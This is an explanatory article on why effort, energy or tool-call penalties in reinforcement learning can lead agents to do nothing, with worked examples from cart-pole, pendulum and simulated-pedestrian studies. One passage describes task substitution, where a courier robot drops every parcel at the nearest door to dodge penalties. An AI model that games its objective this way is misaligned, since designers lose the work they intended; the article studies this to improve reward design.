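# Do effort and resource penalties make agents stop acting?

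## How a price on effort can lead an agent to do nothing

An effort or resource penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an agent's reward for the force, energy, time, computation, tokens or tool calls it uses. Designers add these penalties because motors wear out, batteries run down, and a language model that writes ten pages to answer a simple question wastes money. Often the penalty works as planned and the agent does the same job with less, but in other cases the agent stops doing the job.

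Most such penalties appear in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Most methods also give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps a little over a third of its value. A new agent also needs *exploration*, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn which ones lead to reward.

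With an effort penalty, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

$$\text{expected task reward} - \lambda \times \text{expected cost}$$

where the cost is the measured force, energy or number of calls, and λ is the *penalty weight*. At λ = 0 effort is free. Raise λ far enough and, provided some option is free, no task is worth attempting.

Without a penalty on effort, a standard agent has no built-in reason to prefer rest. An animal saves energy by sitting still, but the agent has no body to tire, and it usually does the same amount of computing at every step whichever action it picks. "Do nothing" is one action in a list, next to "left" and "jump", which is one reason trained game-playing agents often jitter when nothing is at stake. Once every other action carries a penalty, doing nothing becomes a fallback with a guaranteed score of zero.

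### The break-even rule

Take a task worth 1 point. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c* points either way, with the penalty weight already included in *c*. A successful attempt scores 1 − *c* and a failed one scores −*c*, so the expected score is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)(-c) = p - c.$$

Doing nothing scores 0. The agent should therefore act only if *p* exceeds *c*.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used a more general version of this calculation to check published reward functions for self-driving cars. They calculated how reliably a car had to complete a trip, rather than crash halfway, for driving to score as well as staying parked. They found that the functions mostly encouraged too little caution. Of the nine functions with enough detail to check, seven scored the crash above staying parked. None of the nine required safer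 driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Penalties for mishaps can therefore easily be too low.

The obvious fix is to increase the penalty for crashing. Knox and colleagues discuss an objection to this: an agent that still drives badly would correctly learn that it gets more reward by not driving, and could get stuck in "a conservative local optimum of not moving". They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The second approach is a *curriculum*, a training schedule that gets harder over time.

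### Quitting before practice pays

The objection matters because the success rate, *p*, changes with practice. Suppose a success earns 1, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.2, and the agent succeeds 5% of the time at first and 90% of the time once it has practised. Its early attempts score 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 on average, while practised attempts would score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An agent that compares its results so far with the zero it gets for doing nothing will quit and never reach 0.7.

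The agent is right that an attempt at its present skill loses 0.15 on average, but it has no evidence that practice will change this figure. Suppose the skill takes 100 attempts to acquire, all at the beginner's success rate. The agent then loses 15 points in total during practice, and recovers them in 22 practised attempts. It may not even discover that it can sometimes succeed, because its first ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time.

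This problem resembles what psychologists and economists call the hot stove effect. A learner who drops an option after bad early results stops collecting the evidence that could correct a mistaken low estimate, while high estimates get corrected because the learner keeps trying. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that estimates can also be biased when the learner only samples the option less. In his example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Learners sample it twice, then take ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and only one more if they did not. Their final estimates average −0.141, and about 59% of them are negative. Denrell's option has a fixed value, whereas the value in the effort example rises with practice, so a learner that quits misses that improvement as well as the chance to correct its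 estimate.

Giving up can still be sensible. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) covers the general problem of choosing among options whose rewards grow the more often the learner picks them. Blum, Diana and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends*, studied a simpler version with two options. The first gives 1 point per step forever. The second gives nothing until some unknown moment, after which its reward rises steadily. To get as close as possible, in the worst case, to the best achievable total, an agent should try the second option for *T* − √(2*T*/α) steps before giving up and switching to the first, where *T* is the total time and α is its guess at how steeply the reward will climb.

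With 100 steps and a true slope of 1, an agent that guesses the slope correctly persists for about 86 steps, while one that guesses 0.1 gives up after about 55. If the payoff starts at step 60, the first agent earns 800 points and the second about 45. If it starts at step 95, the first ends with 14 points, the second still has about 45, and an agent that never tried would have had 100. The agent can't tell these two cases apart from its early losses, which look the same in both.

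### Four outcomes

An agent that has stopped doing its task may have done so for quite different reasons, and they call for different repairs.

*Justified inaction* is doing nothing when the designer would actually lose more than they gained if the agent acted. Knox and colleagues mention human drivers who refuse to set out in severe weather.

A *mispriced objective* gives inaction the highest score even though the designer wants the task done. The simplest case is a penalty with no reward for success. Li and Shi (2026) trained agents this way in *RLVP*, and success fell to zero in every training run. Heavy discounting can have the same effect by shrinking a distant reward until doing nothing scores best.

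A *learning trap* occurs when training settles on inaction even though some active policy scores higher under the same objective. The learner that quits at a 5% success rate is an example.

In *task substitution*, the agent keeps acting but does something that incurs a smaller penalty than the task. For example, a courier robot might earn a point for each parcel it leaves at a door and lose points for each metre it travels. It may then leave every parcel at the nearest door.

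Inaction is "pathological" only relative to what the designer wanted. An agent that does nothing because its effort penalty is too high has optimised its objective correctly, and Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for a flaw in the reward. Whether inaction is right depends on facts outside the objective. Suppose a task is worth 1 point, the agent would succeed 90% of the time, and each attempt carries a penalty of 1.2 points. Doing nothing scores best. The agent is right to do nothing if the electricity and wear from an attempt really amount to 1.2 points, but if they amount to only 0.2, the designer set the penalty too high.

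### The diagnostic test

One calculation separates most of these cases. Take a competent active policy, which may be a hand-written controller, a human demonstration or an agent trained some other way, and score it under the objective exactly as written, with the same penalty weight, discount factor and time limit. Then score inaction. If the active policy wins, the failure is a learning trap. If it loses, the objective is mispriced or the inaction is justified, and only the real cost of acting can settle which. (For task substitution, score the intended task against the substitute in the same way.)

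Knox and colleagues, among others, proposed judging a reward function separately from the learning algorithm. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) shows why the two need separating. It defines a reward function as correct if the best policy under it is the one the designer wanted. Of roughly 10 million random reward functions for a small grid world, 5,000 were correct, but these differed widely in how quickly a standard learner came to match the desired policy, so a correct reward function can still lead to slow learning.

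Mountain Car, a standard exercise, illustrates the test. An underpowered car sits in a valley and has to rock back and forth to climb the hill on the right. According to Gym's *Mountain Car Continuous* documentation, the car loses 0.1 times the square of its force at each step and gains 100 at the goal, with a limit of 999 steps. Force cannot exceed 1, so a car that uses full force at every step and reaches the goal on the last one still scores +0.1, while standing still scores 0. Every success therefore beats inaction, but an agent can still fall into a learning trap. The task description *MountainCarContinuous v0* warns that an agent which does not reach the target soon enough will work out that "it is better not to move".

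With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that uses full force and succeeds only on the last step scores about −10, which is worse than the zero for doing nothing. A policy that uses full force and succeeds in 100 steps scores about +31. Inaction should therefore be compared with a competent policy, because a policy that succeeds too late could make it look as if the objective favors inaction when the agent is actually stuck in a trap.

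*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) provides the clearest experimental example. Agents had to find an invisible path across a grid, and a wrong step sent them back to the start. Reaching the goal earned 1 point. With no penalty, six neural network designs succeeded in 6% to 20% of test runs. The researchers then subtracted 1/128 of a point for each step off the path. Runs lasted at most 128 steps, so any run that reached the goal still scored higher than doing nothing, before discounting. Even so, the success rate of all six designs fell to 0.00, averaged over ten training runs each. The agents kept choosing actions more or less at random, but only where they had learned that they would not be penalized.

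Malegaonkar and colleagues found that a small extra reward for visiting unfamiliar places reversed the collapse. They tried two bonuses, one 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other 0.3 times. Both returned the same network design to a success rate of 58% or 59%, about what it reached with a bonus and no penalty. The smaller bonus could not have offset the penalty, so they conclude that the bonuses worked by breaking the stagnation. A matched penalty in a second task caused no collapse, which they attribute to the lack of a penalty-free state where the agent could settle.

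*Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that steered a simple model of the climate and economy and were penalized for each policy measure they used. One family of algorithms took only the default action, which carried no penalty. Another family, trained with the same reward, used penalized measures early on and scored higher. Doing nothing was therefore not the best policy under that reward, and the paper attributes the first family's inaction to a lack of exploration. The comparison rests on three training runs per algorithm.

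Finding one active policy that beats inaction is enough to prove a trap, but finding one that does worse proves little, because an untried policy may still beat inaction.

Even an objective with well-set penalties can teach an agent to do nothing if the task is hard. Li and Shi used a method that samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every attempt fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them and cancels out. Until an attempt succeeds, the agent learns only from differences in the penalties, and the easiest way to avoid penalties is to stop acting.

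Li and Shi kept their agent from becoming passive by keeping the reward for success, penalising specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, rewarding the compliant alternative, and starting from a few demonstrations. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Task success was around 10% with or without the penalty. This is good evidence that a penalty need not make an agent passive, but penalising harmful actions is easier than penalising effort. An agent can avoid a penalty for deleting files by doing something else, whereas an effort penalty also applies to the actions that the task needs.

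### Charging some actions or charging every step

An equal penalty on every time step works differently, because it applies whether the agent rests or works. If the length of the run is fixed, the penalty lowers every policy's total reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. If reaching the goal ends the run, the penalty favors policies that get there sooner.

A penalty on each step can also help exploration. Sowerby and colleagues replicated a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about a learner that starts by valuing every action at zero. If only the goal gives a reward, the learner has no reward to guide it and wanders until it reaches the goal by accident, which can take time that grows exponentially with the number of situations. If it loses a point at each step, it values every action it has tried below those it has not, so it tries new ones. The number of steps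 it needs then grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of situations.

If only effort is penalized, the same learner tries each action that takes effort, lowers its estimate of that action's value, and ends up staying where it is, because that is the only option it still values at zero. The same updates that led it to explore when resting was also penalized now keep it in place.

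Small details of the reward can determine whether an agent acts or does nothing. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines a navigation reward with an added term for getting closer to the goal. In its original form, the term also gave a small bonus for each step spent standing still. Shifting the term's underlying scale by a constant turned that bonus into a small penalty and left the reward for progress unchanged. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a penalty one fortieth the size of the success reward made a language-model agent explore more. Compared with an otherwise identical agent without the penalty, it reduced repeated observations much faster, covered more of its environment, and moved ahead in success rate after the first 50 training steps.

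A penalty on every step can backfire when failure also ends the run, because the agent may be penalized less for a quick failure than for a slow success.

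## Swinging up a pendulum when force costs points

A pole hangs from a cart that slides along a rail. An agent can push the cart left, push it right or leave it alone, and has to swing the pole upright and keep it there. It earns points only while the pole is nearly vertical, and every push subtracts a small amount from its score. Swinging the pole up takes a series of well-timed pushes, so the agent loses points before it can earn any. It loses none if it leaves the cart alone.

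In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated this task in ten-second runs, with the agent choosing a force every hundredth of a second. Each push used 10 units of force and lost the agent 0.01 points. The agent earned 1 point for every step on which the pole was within about 18 degrees of vertical, with the cart near the middle and both moving slowly. An agent that pushed on all 1,000 steps would lose 10 points, which it could earn back by balancing the pole for a tenth of a second.

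They first tried DQN (deep Q-network), a standard method in which a neural network estimates how many points each action will eventually bring. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore. The share of random actions started at 100% and fell to zero. The agent learned to stay motionless whether this share fell quickly or slowly.

Random pushes to the left and right mostly cancel out, so the pole hardly rises. The network is trained on many pushes that each lose 0.01 points and earn nothing, so it learns that pushing lowers the score.

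Random exploration scales badly even in a simpler puzzle. An agent drops through a grid of *N* rows, moving left or right at each one, and gets a reward of 1 only if it goes right every time. The penalties for moving right total only about 0.01 points, but an agent that picks at random succeeds just once in 2^*N* attempts on average, or about once in 10^15 with 50 rows.

### A heavier charge, and one method that coped

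Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the cart-pole task harder. Moving the cart now cost 0.1 points, and the cart had to be within 0.1 units of the center for the agent to score. An agent that picks uniformly among the three actions pushes on two thirds of its 1,000 steps, so it pays

$$1000 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.1 \approx 67 \text{ points}$$

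per run, while standing still costs nothing. To break even, it would have to hold the pole upright for about 67 steps by accident. The task is still well worth doing, though. An agent that pushed on every step but kept the pole balanced for the last 700 would finish with 600 points.

They compared four methods: DQN, a leading continuous-control method called D4PG, an ensemble of networks trained on different samples of the agent's experience, and the same ensemble with a "prior" added. Only the ensemble with the prior ever earned a positive reward.

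Each trained network is paired with a prior, a second network whose random weights never change, and their outputs are added. Training corrects the sum where the agent has data, but the prior's random influence remains elsewhere, so some members of the ensemble will happen to predict a high reward there. The agent picks one member at the start of each run and follows its estimates to the end, so it will accept the penalties for a long series of pushes if that member predicts a high enough reward after them. A plain ensemble can't do this because, once it has seen only zeros and penalties, its members tend to predict that there is nothing to gain.

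When Osband and colleagues scaled down the random prior networks, the agent went back to standing still, and when they scaled them up, it took longer to correct its overestimates of reward. On the grid puzzle, the number of attempts the method needed grew roughly with the cube of *N*, instead of doubling with every row. A bonus for rarely visited places, which had worked for Malegaonkar and colleagues' agents, did much worse on that puzzle, even with exact visit counts.

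An ensemble of this kind also solved the 2017 version of the cart-pole task, using the same network architecture as the DQN agent that had stayed motionless. DQN's network was therefore large enough to represent a solution. (Simpler networks were not: with a linear or single-layer network, the ensemble failed too.)

### How averaging hides the reward

These agents estimate the value of each action directly. Others first learn a model of how the pendulum moves, then use it to simulate plans and choose one. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) tested the second kind on a pendulum, varying the penalty weight and keeping the rest of the reward the same.

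A run lasted 400 steps, and the agent could earn up to 1 point per step by holding the pendulum upright and nearly still. Forces up to a tenth of the maximum carried no penalty. Above that, the penalty rose quickly toward its full value, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points per step depending on the experiment.

Curi and colleagues compared three ways of planning with an uncertain model. Greedy planning picks the plan with the best average score across the models that fit the data. Thompson sampling draws one of those models at random for each run and plans as if it were true. Their own method, H-UCRL ("hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning"), plans for the best outcome that the data allow. For the model, they tried two kinds of neural-network ensemble and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction. They left out Thompson sampling with the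 Gaussian process because it needed too much computation.

With no penalty, all the methods solved the task about equally well. With a penalty of 0.1, greedy planning only sometimes found the swing-up. At 0.2, the greedy planner stopped applying force altogether, and only H-UCRL succeeded, with all three kinds of model.

The reason is how the planner combines predictions from its candidate models. At first, the agent has data only from near the bottom of the swing, so the models agree there but disagree about what happens higher up. The same series of pushes therefore sends the simulated pendulum to a different place in each model, and only a few simulations end with it upright. But the penalty for the pushes is the same in every simulation, because it depends only on the force the agent chooses.

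Suppose that a swing-up takes 100 steps of strong pushing, after which the pendulum stays up for the remaining 300 with only gentle, free corrections. A success then earns 300 points. If 5% of the simulations succeed and the others earn nothing, the average reward is 15 points. The pushes cost nothing with no penalty, 10 points at a weight of 0.1 and 20 points at 0.2, so the plan's average score is +15, +5 or −5. Doing nothing scores 0, so at 0.2 a greedy planner leaves the pendulum hanging. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

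The break-even rule applies again, though here the 5% comes from the agent's ignorance of the upper half of the swing, not from the rate at which real attempts succeed. The plan might work every time if the agent tried it. But, as with the hot stove effect, an agent that doesn't push never collects the data that could correct its estimate, so it reaches the same conclusion the next time it plans.

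### Planning for the best plausible outcome

H-UCRL changes how the planner treats the error bars. At each simulated step, the model predicts the next state with some margin of error, and the planner chooses both the force and where within that margin the pendulum will land:

$$\text{next state} = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1.$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the force, μ is the model's best prediction and σ is its uncertainty. β limits how far the planner can depart from that prediction, and η selects a favorable outcome within that limit, with one value for each predicted quantity. The planner chooses both the force and η, but only force is penalized. An ordinary planning algorithm can therefore do the job by treating η as an extra set of controls.

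In the example above, the planner looks for a series of pushes that would bring the pendulum upright with the best plausible luck. If it finds one, the plan scores 300 − 20 = 280 points instead of −5, and the agent tries it. The agent controls only the force, not the luck, so the real pendulum will probably not follow the planned path. But the attempt produces data from higher up the swing, which shrinks the error bars there and reduces how much luck the next plan can assume. If the pendulum could never reach the top, the error bars would eventually shrink until even the luckiest plan lost points, and the agent would justifiably stop pushing.

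Curi and colleagues saw much the same sequence in their simulations. H-UCRL found an imagined route to the top in the first run, and over later runs the imagined and real movements came to match. With a higher penalty, it used less force, as a designer would want, but took longer to find the swing-up.

The same comparison on a cart-pole used a penalty that grew with the square of the force, which ranged from -3 to 3. The agent could earn at most 1 point per step. At a penalty weight of 0.05, full force lost the agent 0.45 points per step, and H-UCRL outperformed the other methods. At 0.2, full force lost it 1.8 points per step, so an agent could come out ahead only by using full force in bursts. Random forces at that weight would have lost about 120 points over a 200-step run. H-UCRL still found a swing-up after the fifth run. Thompson sampling found one in only one trial, after the 35th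 run, and greedy planning did not find one.

Curi and colleagues were surprised that Thompson sampling failed, since an agent that draws a random model should sometimes draw a favorable one. They checked whether it was planning successfully in models that turned out to be wrong, but its simulated scores were also low. They attribute the failure to having only five networks to draw from. One network may make favorable predictions about the lower part of the swing and another about the upper part, with none favorable all the way up. H-UCRL can combine the favorable parts because it chooses again at each step which plausible outcome to assume. The random priors in Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer's ensemble address a similar lack of variety by making its members disagree wherever there are no data.

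Curi and colleagues also proved that H-UCRL's average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero as the number of runs grows, provided it uses a Gaussian-process model and some assumptions about smoothness and accurate error bars hold. But the bound on the shortfall includes a factor raised to the power of the number of steps in a run, so for a 400-step task it gives little idea of how long the agent will need to learn. The experiments are better evidence that the method is practical.

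### Applying the diagnostic test

In the 2017 and 2018 cart-pole experiments and on the pendulum, one method found a policy that scored above zero, while agents trained with another method under the same reward stayed still. Standing still was therefore not the best policy in any of these experiments. The motionless agents got stuck during learning because of how they explored, since the penalty was the same for both methods.

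Discounting makes the margin between swinging up and standing still narrower than it is in the raw scores. The successful agents in Osband and colleagues' 2017 experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.01 points per push, a policy that pushes on each of the first 300 steps and then balances the pole without further penalty has a discounted score of about +4, compared with 0 for standing still. At 0.1 points per push, the same policy scores about −5, while a faster swing-up that took only 200 steps would score about +5. With the heavier penalty, as in Mountain Car, the agent does better than standing still only if it succeeds quickly.

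### Whether sparse reward is the real cause

One could object that the agent fails to act because the reward is *sparse*, not because force is penalized. A sparse reward is one the agent gets in only a few situations, and an agent that never finds it has no reason to do anything in particular, whatever the penalty for force.

In *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019), the basic POLITEX algorithm learned not to move the cart at all in a cart-pole task with sparse rewards, even though the paper mentions no penalty for moving. It collected rewards only with the help of a second policy, trained separately to seek out states in which the pole was up. In *SOMBRL* (2025), a greedy method trained on real hardware with a sparse reward succeeded in one of five attempts and learned to stay at the starting position in the others.

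Cassano and Sayed (2019), in *ISL*, held the penalty at 0.1 per move and varied how sparse the reward was over 20 levels. At the easiest level, the pole only had to be above horizontal. At the hardest, it had to be within about 18 degrees of vertical, with the cart almost exactly in the center. The ensemble with random priors found near-optimal policies up to about level 10, then fell behind Cassano and Sayed's own method, which favors actions with uncertain value estimates. Every method failed at the hardest level. So a sparser reward does make the task harder when the penalty stays the same.

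But Curi and colleagues kept the sparse reward fixed in their pendulum task and varied the penalty instead. Every method solved the task when the penalty weight was 0, so the sparse reward alone did not stop them in that case. The greedy planner failed only when force was penalized.

Curi and colleagues' other tasks help separate the two causes. In two robot-arm tasks, the reward depended at every step on the distance to a goal, and all the methods did equally well at every penalty tested. When they made the reward sparse in one of these tasks, H-UCRL outperformed the other methods, particularly at larger penalties. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated animal is rewarded for running fast, so the reward is not sparse, yet greedy planning and Thompson sampling still got stuck on poor policies when the penalty was large. H-UCRL learned faster on this task even with no penalty, so part of its advantage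 came from coping with complicated movement.

The evidence suggests that the two causes reinforce each other. When reward is sparse and there is no penalty, the agent loses nothing by wandering and may eventually stumble on the reward. A penalty makes wandering worse than standing still, so the agent learns to avoid the movements that could have found the reward. When rewards are frequent, the agent can usually learn that moving earns reward before the penalties discourage it. This also suggests two fixes besides better exploration: a curriculum, which some designers of walking robots use, or a penalty for every time step, even when the agent stands still.

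### What newer methods achieve

Encouraging an agent to vary its actions is not enough. Cassano and Sayed also tested SBEED, which rewards varied actions, and it failed at every level of difficulty.

Methods that track uncertainty can do better. In *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Russo and Proutiere (2024) designed an agent that concentrates its trials where it needs more data to tell which action is best. On the same family of cart-pole tasks, it learned to hold the pole up faster than the ensemble with random priors. Information-directed sampling, which also tracks uncertainty, gave unsatisfactory results even after Russo and Proutiere improved its starting values.

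Optimism also works with larger systems. *SOMBRL* adds it to several existing methods, including Dreamer, which learns a model of its surroundings from images. When actions were penalized, ordinary Dreamer explored too little, and the optimistic version performed much better. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024), an agent that modeled movement and reward together learned more efficiently under an action penalty than one that was optimistic about the next state without linking it to the reward.

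Optimistic exploration can fail when an agent must take a penalty to see its rewards. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent sees its rewards only after pushing a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic agent tries an uncertain action because it might be the best one available. Pushing the button is never the best action in itself, since it brings only a penalty and information, so the agent never pushes it and never learns where the rewards are. The pendulum task doesn't have this problem, because an agent that gets the pendulum upright sees the points immediately.

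## Simulated pedestrians rewarded only for saving energy

A pendulum agent that applies no force is not penalized, but a pedestrian burns energy even when standing. In a simulation that counts energy realistically, a pedestrian agent therefore keeps losing reward until it reaches its destination. This should give it a reason to walk even if its reward depends only on energy. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) explained why the agent may stand still anyway.

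Virtual crowds fill the background of films and games and help planners test evacuations. Each agent has to walk from a starting point to a destination without bumping into the others. Designers usually reward agents with a weighted sum of terms for arriving, getting closer, keeping a comfortable speed and avoiding collisions, but the weights are largely arbitrary. Energy use is an appealing replacement because physiologists have measured how much energy walking takes.

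### The most efficient walking speed

Kwiatkowski and colleagues use a formula fitted to the oxygen consumption of people on treadmills. At a speed of *v* metres per second, a typical adult uses

$$P(v) = 2.23 + 1.26v^2$$

joules per kilogram of body mass each second. The first number is the energy needed just to stand there. Dividing by speed gives the energy per metre:

$$\frac{P(v)}{v} = \frac{2.23}{v} + 1.26v.$$

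A slow walker spends a lot on standing energy because the trip takes so long, while a fast walker spends a lot on movement. The total is lowest where the slope is zero, so

$$-\frac{2.23}{v^2} + 1.26 = 0, \qquad v^* = \sqrt{\frac{2.23}{1.26}} \approx 1.33 \text{ m/s}.$$

At that speed the walker uses 4.46 joules per kilogram each second, exactly twice the standing rate. Each metre takes 2√(2.23 × 1.26) ≈ 3.35 joules per kilogram.

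*Least-effort trajectories lead to emergent crowd behaviors* (Guy, Curtis and colleagues, 2012) used the same formula and noted that 1.33 m/s matches the average speed people walk at when they have room. Most of the studies reviewed in *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (McAllister, Chen and Selinger, 2025) also found that people prefer a speed close to the one that minimizes total energy per metre. Some studies found a better match after subtracting the energy the body uses at rest, which gives a lower speed. That subtraction is risky when designing an agent, because if the whole 2.23 is removed, standing still carries no penalty and an agent with no other reward has no reason to move.

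### Failed attempts cost more than resting

In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' worked example, the destination is 8 metres away, the agent makes 12 decisions per second, and the run ends after 200 decisions, or about 16.7 seconds. Walking straight there at 1.33 m/s takes about 6 seconds and uses 26.8 joules per kilogram. Standing still for the whole run uses 37.2 joules per kilogram, so walking scores better when there is no discounting.

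An agent that starts out standing may never discover this, because standing still is a *local optimum*, meaning that every small change from it makes the score worse. If the agent walks toward the destination at 0.3 m/s, it runs out of time before arriving, so it uses the full 16.7 seconds of standing energy plus the energy of moving. The total rises with speed until 0.48 m/s, where the agent arrives just in time after using 42.0. Walking uses less energy than standing only above about 0.57 m/s.

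Direction is a bigger problem, because an untrained agent doesn't know which way to go. If it walks at the efficient speed in the wrong direction until time runs out, it uses 74.3, twice as much as it would have used standing. If each success uses 26.8 and each failure 74.3, an agent that walks at 1.33 m/s has to succeed in about 78% of its attempts to use less energy than one that never moves. An untrained agent will succeed far less often, but it can save energy right away by slowing down, so training pushes it to slow down.

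So far this is a learning trap of the same kind as the cart-pole's.

### Discounting makes standing the best policy

The second failure is worse, because a better learner wouldn't avoid it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals become

$$\text{standing: } \frac{2.23}{12} \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{200}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 16.1$$

$$\text{walking at 1.33 m/s: } \frac{4.46}{12} \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{72.2}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 19.2.$$

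The exponent 72.2 is the number of steps the walk takes. Standing now has the lower cost, and changing speed doesn't rescue the walker:

| Constant speed (m/s) | Energy used (J/kg) | Energy with discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.2 | 16.1 |
| 0.48 (arrives as time runs out) | 42.0 | 18.2 |
| 0.75 | 31.3 | 17.7 |
| 1.33 | 26.8 | 19.2 |
| 2 (the simulator's maximum) | 29.1 | 23.2 |

The walk with the highest discounted return is slow, at around 0.75 m/s, and still scores lower than standing still. Standing still is therefore the global optimum, the best of all available policies, which means the objective's rewards and penalties are badly weighted.

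The walker uses energy at twice the standing rate for the first 6 seconds and none after that, while the agent that stays put keeps using energy until the run ends. Without discounting, the walker uses an extra 13.4 at the start and saves 23.8 later. With discounting, the extra use falls only to 9.6 because it comes early, while the later saving falls to 6.5, so walking uses more energy than it saves.

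The discount factor of 0.99 applies twelve times a second, so a penalty loses half its weight in under 6 seconds, about as long as the walk takes. If the agent made one decision per second with the same factor, walking would easily be the better choice. A designer could therefore make a walking agent stand still just by having it make decisions more often without adjusting the discount factor.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) shows how the discount factor can change which choice is best, using a choice between 1 point now and 2 points five steps later. A small discount factor favors the first and a large one the second, so for common algorithms the factor "actually changes the problem being solved". In the pedestrian example, raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.995 makes walking better than standing, because the discounted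 penalty is then 22.6 for walking at 1.33 m/s and 23.5 for standing.

### Changing the discount or the time limit

Kwiatkowski and colleagues list removing discounting as one of several possible solutions. This makes walking the best policy again in this example, but the local optimum remains, and training can become less stable. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO, the training algorithm Kwiatkowski and colleagues used, on simulated robots. Without discounting, PPO often failed badly unless the agent could observe how much time was left. One agent without this information learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for not falling over.

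Another option is to change how future rewards are discounted. *UGAE* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2023) adapts a standard training method to work with any schedule of weights on future rewards, including one that counts rewards fully up to a cutoff and ignores later ones. For the 8-metre walk, the cutoff would have to be more than 144 steps away. With a nearer cutoff, walking would not save energy over the steps that count.

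The time limit causes trouble of its own, even without discounting. Standing for *T* seconds uses 2.23*T*, while walking *d* metres at the efficient speed uses 3.35*d*. Walking therefore wins only if

$$T > \frac{2d}{v^*}.$$

The time limit has to be at least twice as long as the walk. For 8 metres, the minimum is 12 seconds, so the 16.7-second limit is long enough. For 20 metres, the length of the corridors in the 2022 experiments, the minimum is 30 seconds. An agent with only 16.7 seconds could walk the 20 metres in 15 seconds, but it would use less energy by staying where it was.

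Whether the agent is wrong to stay depends on what the time limit represents. If a pedestrian has to be somewhere in 3 seconds and can't make it, setting off is a waste. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid world like this, with a penalty of 1 for each move, no penalty for staying put, and only three steps per run. An agent that could observe the remaining time went to the nearest goal when it could reach it and otherwise, justifiably, stayed where it was. In crowd simulation, though, the limit is usually there because the programmer has to restart the simulation at some point, and the pedestrian still needs to cross the road after 200 steps.

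For limits of that second kind, Pardo and colleagues recommend that the learner add an estimate of what would have happened next, instead of assuming that penalties stop when the run ends. A stationary pedestrian would then keep losing points for standing. Without discounting, this fixes the problem completely, since the total penalty for standing forever is larger than for any walk. With a discount factor of 0.99 it helps much less, because penalties in the distant future carry almost no weight. Standing forever then loses 18.6 points, slightly more than the 17.7 lost on a slow 8-metre walk. For a 10-metre trip, standing still again has the smaller penalty, however long the run.

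### Paying for progress

Kwiatkowski and colleagues returned to the problem in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and analyzed a different repair, which is to keep the energy penalty and add a reward for getting closer to the destination. Suppose the agent earns *k* points for each metre of progress and loses the same *k* for each metre it moves away. Walking straight toward the destination then earns

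$$kv - 2.23 - 1.26v^2$$

points per second, while standing still earns −2.23. Walking does better whenever *kv* is greater than 1.26*v*². At the efficient speed of 1.33 m/s, this requires

$$k > \sqrt{2.23 \times 1.26} \approx 1.68.$$

Above that value, an agent walking at 1.33 m/s does better than a stationary one in every second of the walk, so no discount factor can reverse the ranking. (Smaller values of *k* also make some walking speeds better than standing, but only slower ones.)

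Getting the agent to walk at the right speed takes a larger reward. At *k* = 1.68 with a discount factor of 0.99, the best speed for the 8-metre trip is about 1.1 m/s. The walker still loses points every second, and discounting rewards it for putting some of those losses off. At *k* = 10, each second of walking earns a large profit, so the agent wants its profits early and goes at the simulator's maximum of 2 m/s. Between these lies a value at which the walker neither gains nor loses by waiting:

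$$k = 2\sqrt{2.23 \times 1.26} \approx 3.35.$$

With this value the points earned per second simplify to

$$-1.26\,(v - 1.33)^2.$$

At 1.33 m/s, the reward for progress cancels the energy penalty, so the agent scores zero. At any other speed it loses points. Because zero rewards remain zero after discounting, 1.33 m/s is the best speed for any discount factor and any time limit long enough for the agent to arrive.

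The repair works because 3.35 is also the energy that an efficient walker uses per metre. An agent that stops 5 metres short misses out on 5 × 3.35 points, which equals the energy it would have used to walk the rest of the way, so it no longer saves anything by stopping early.

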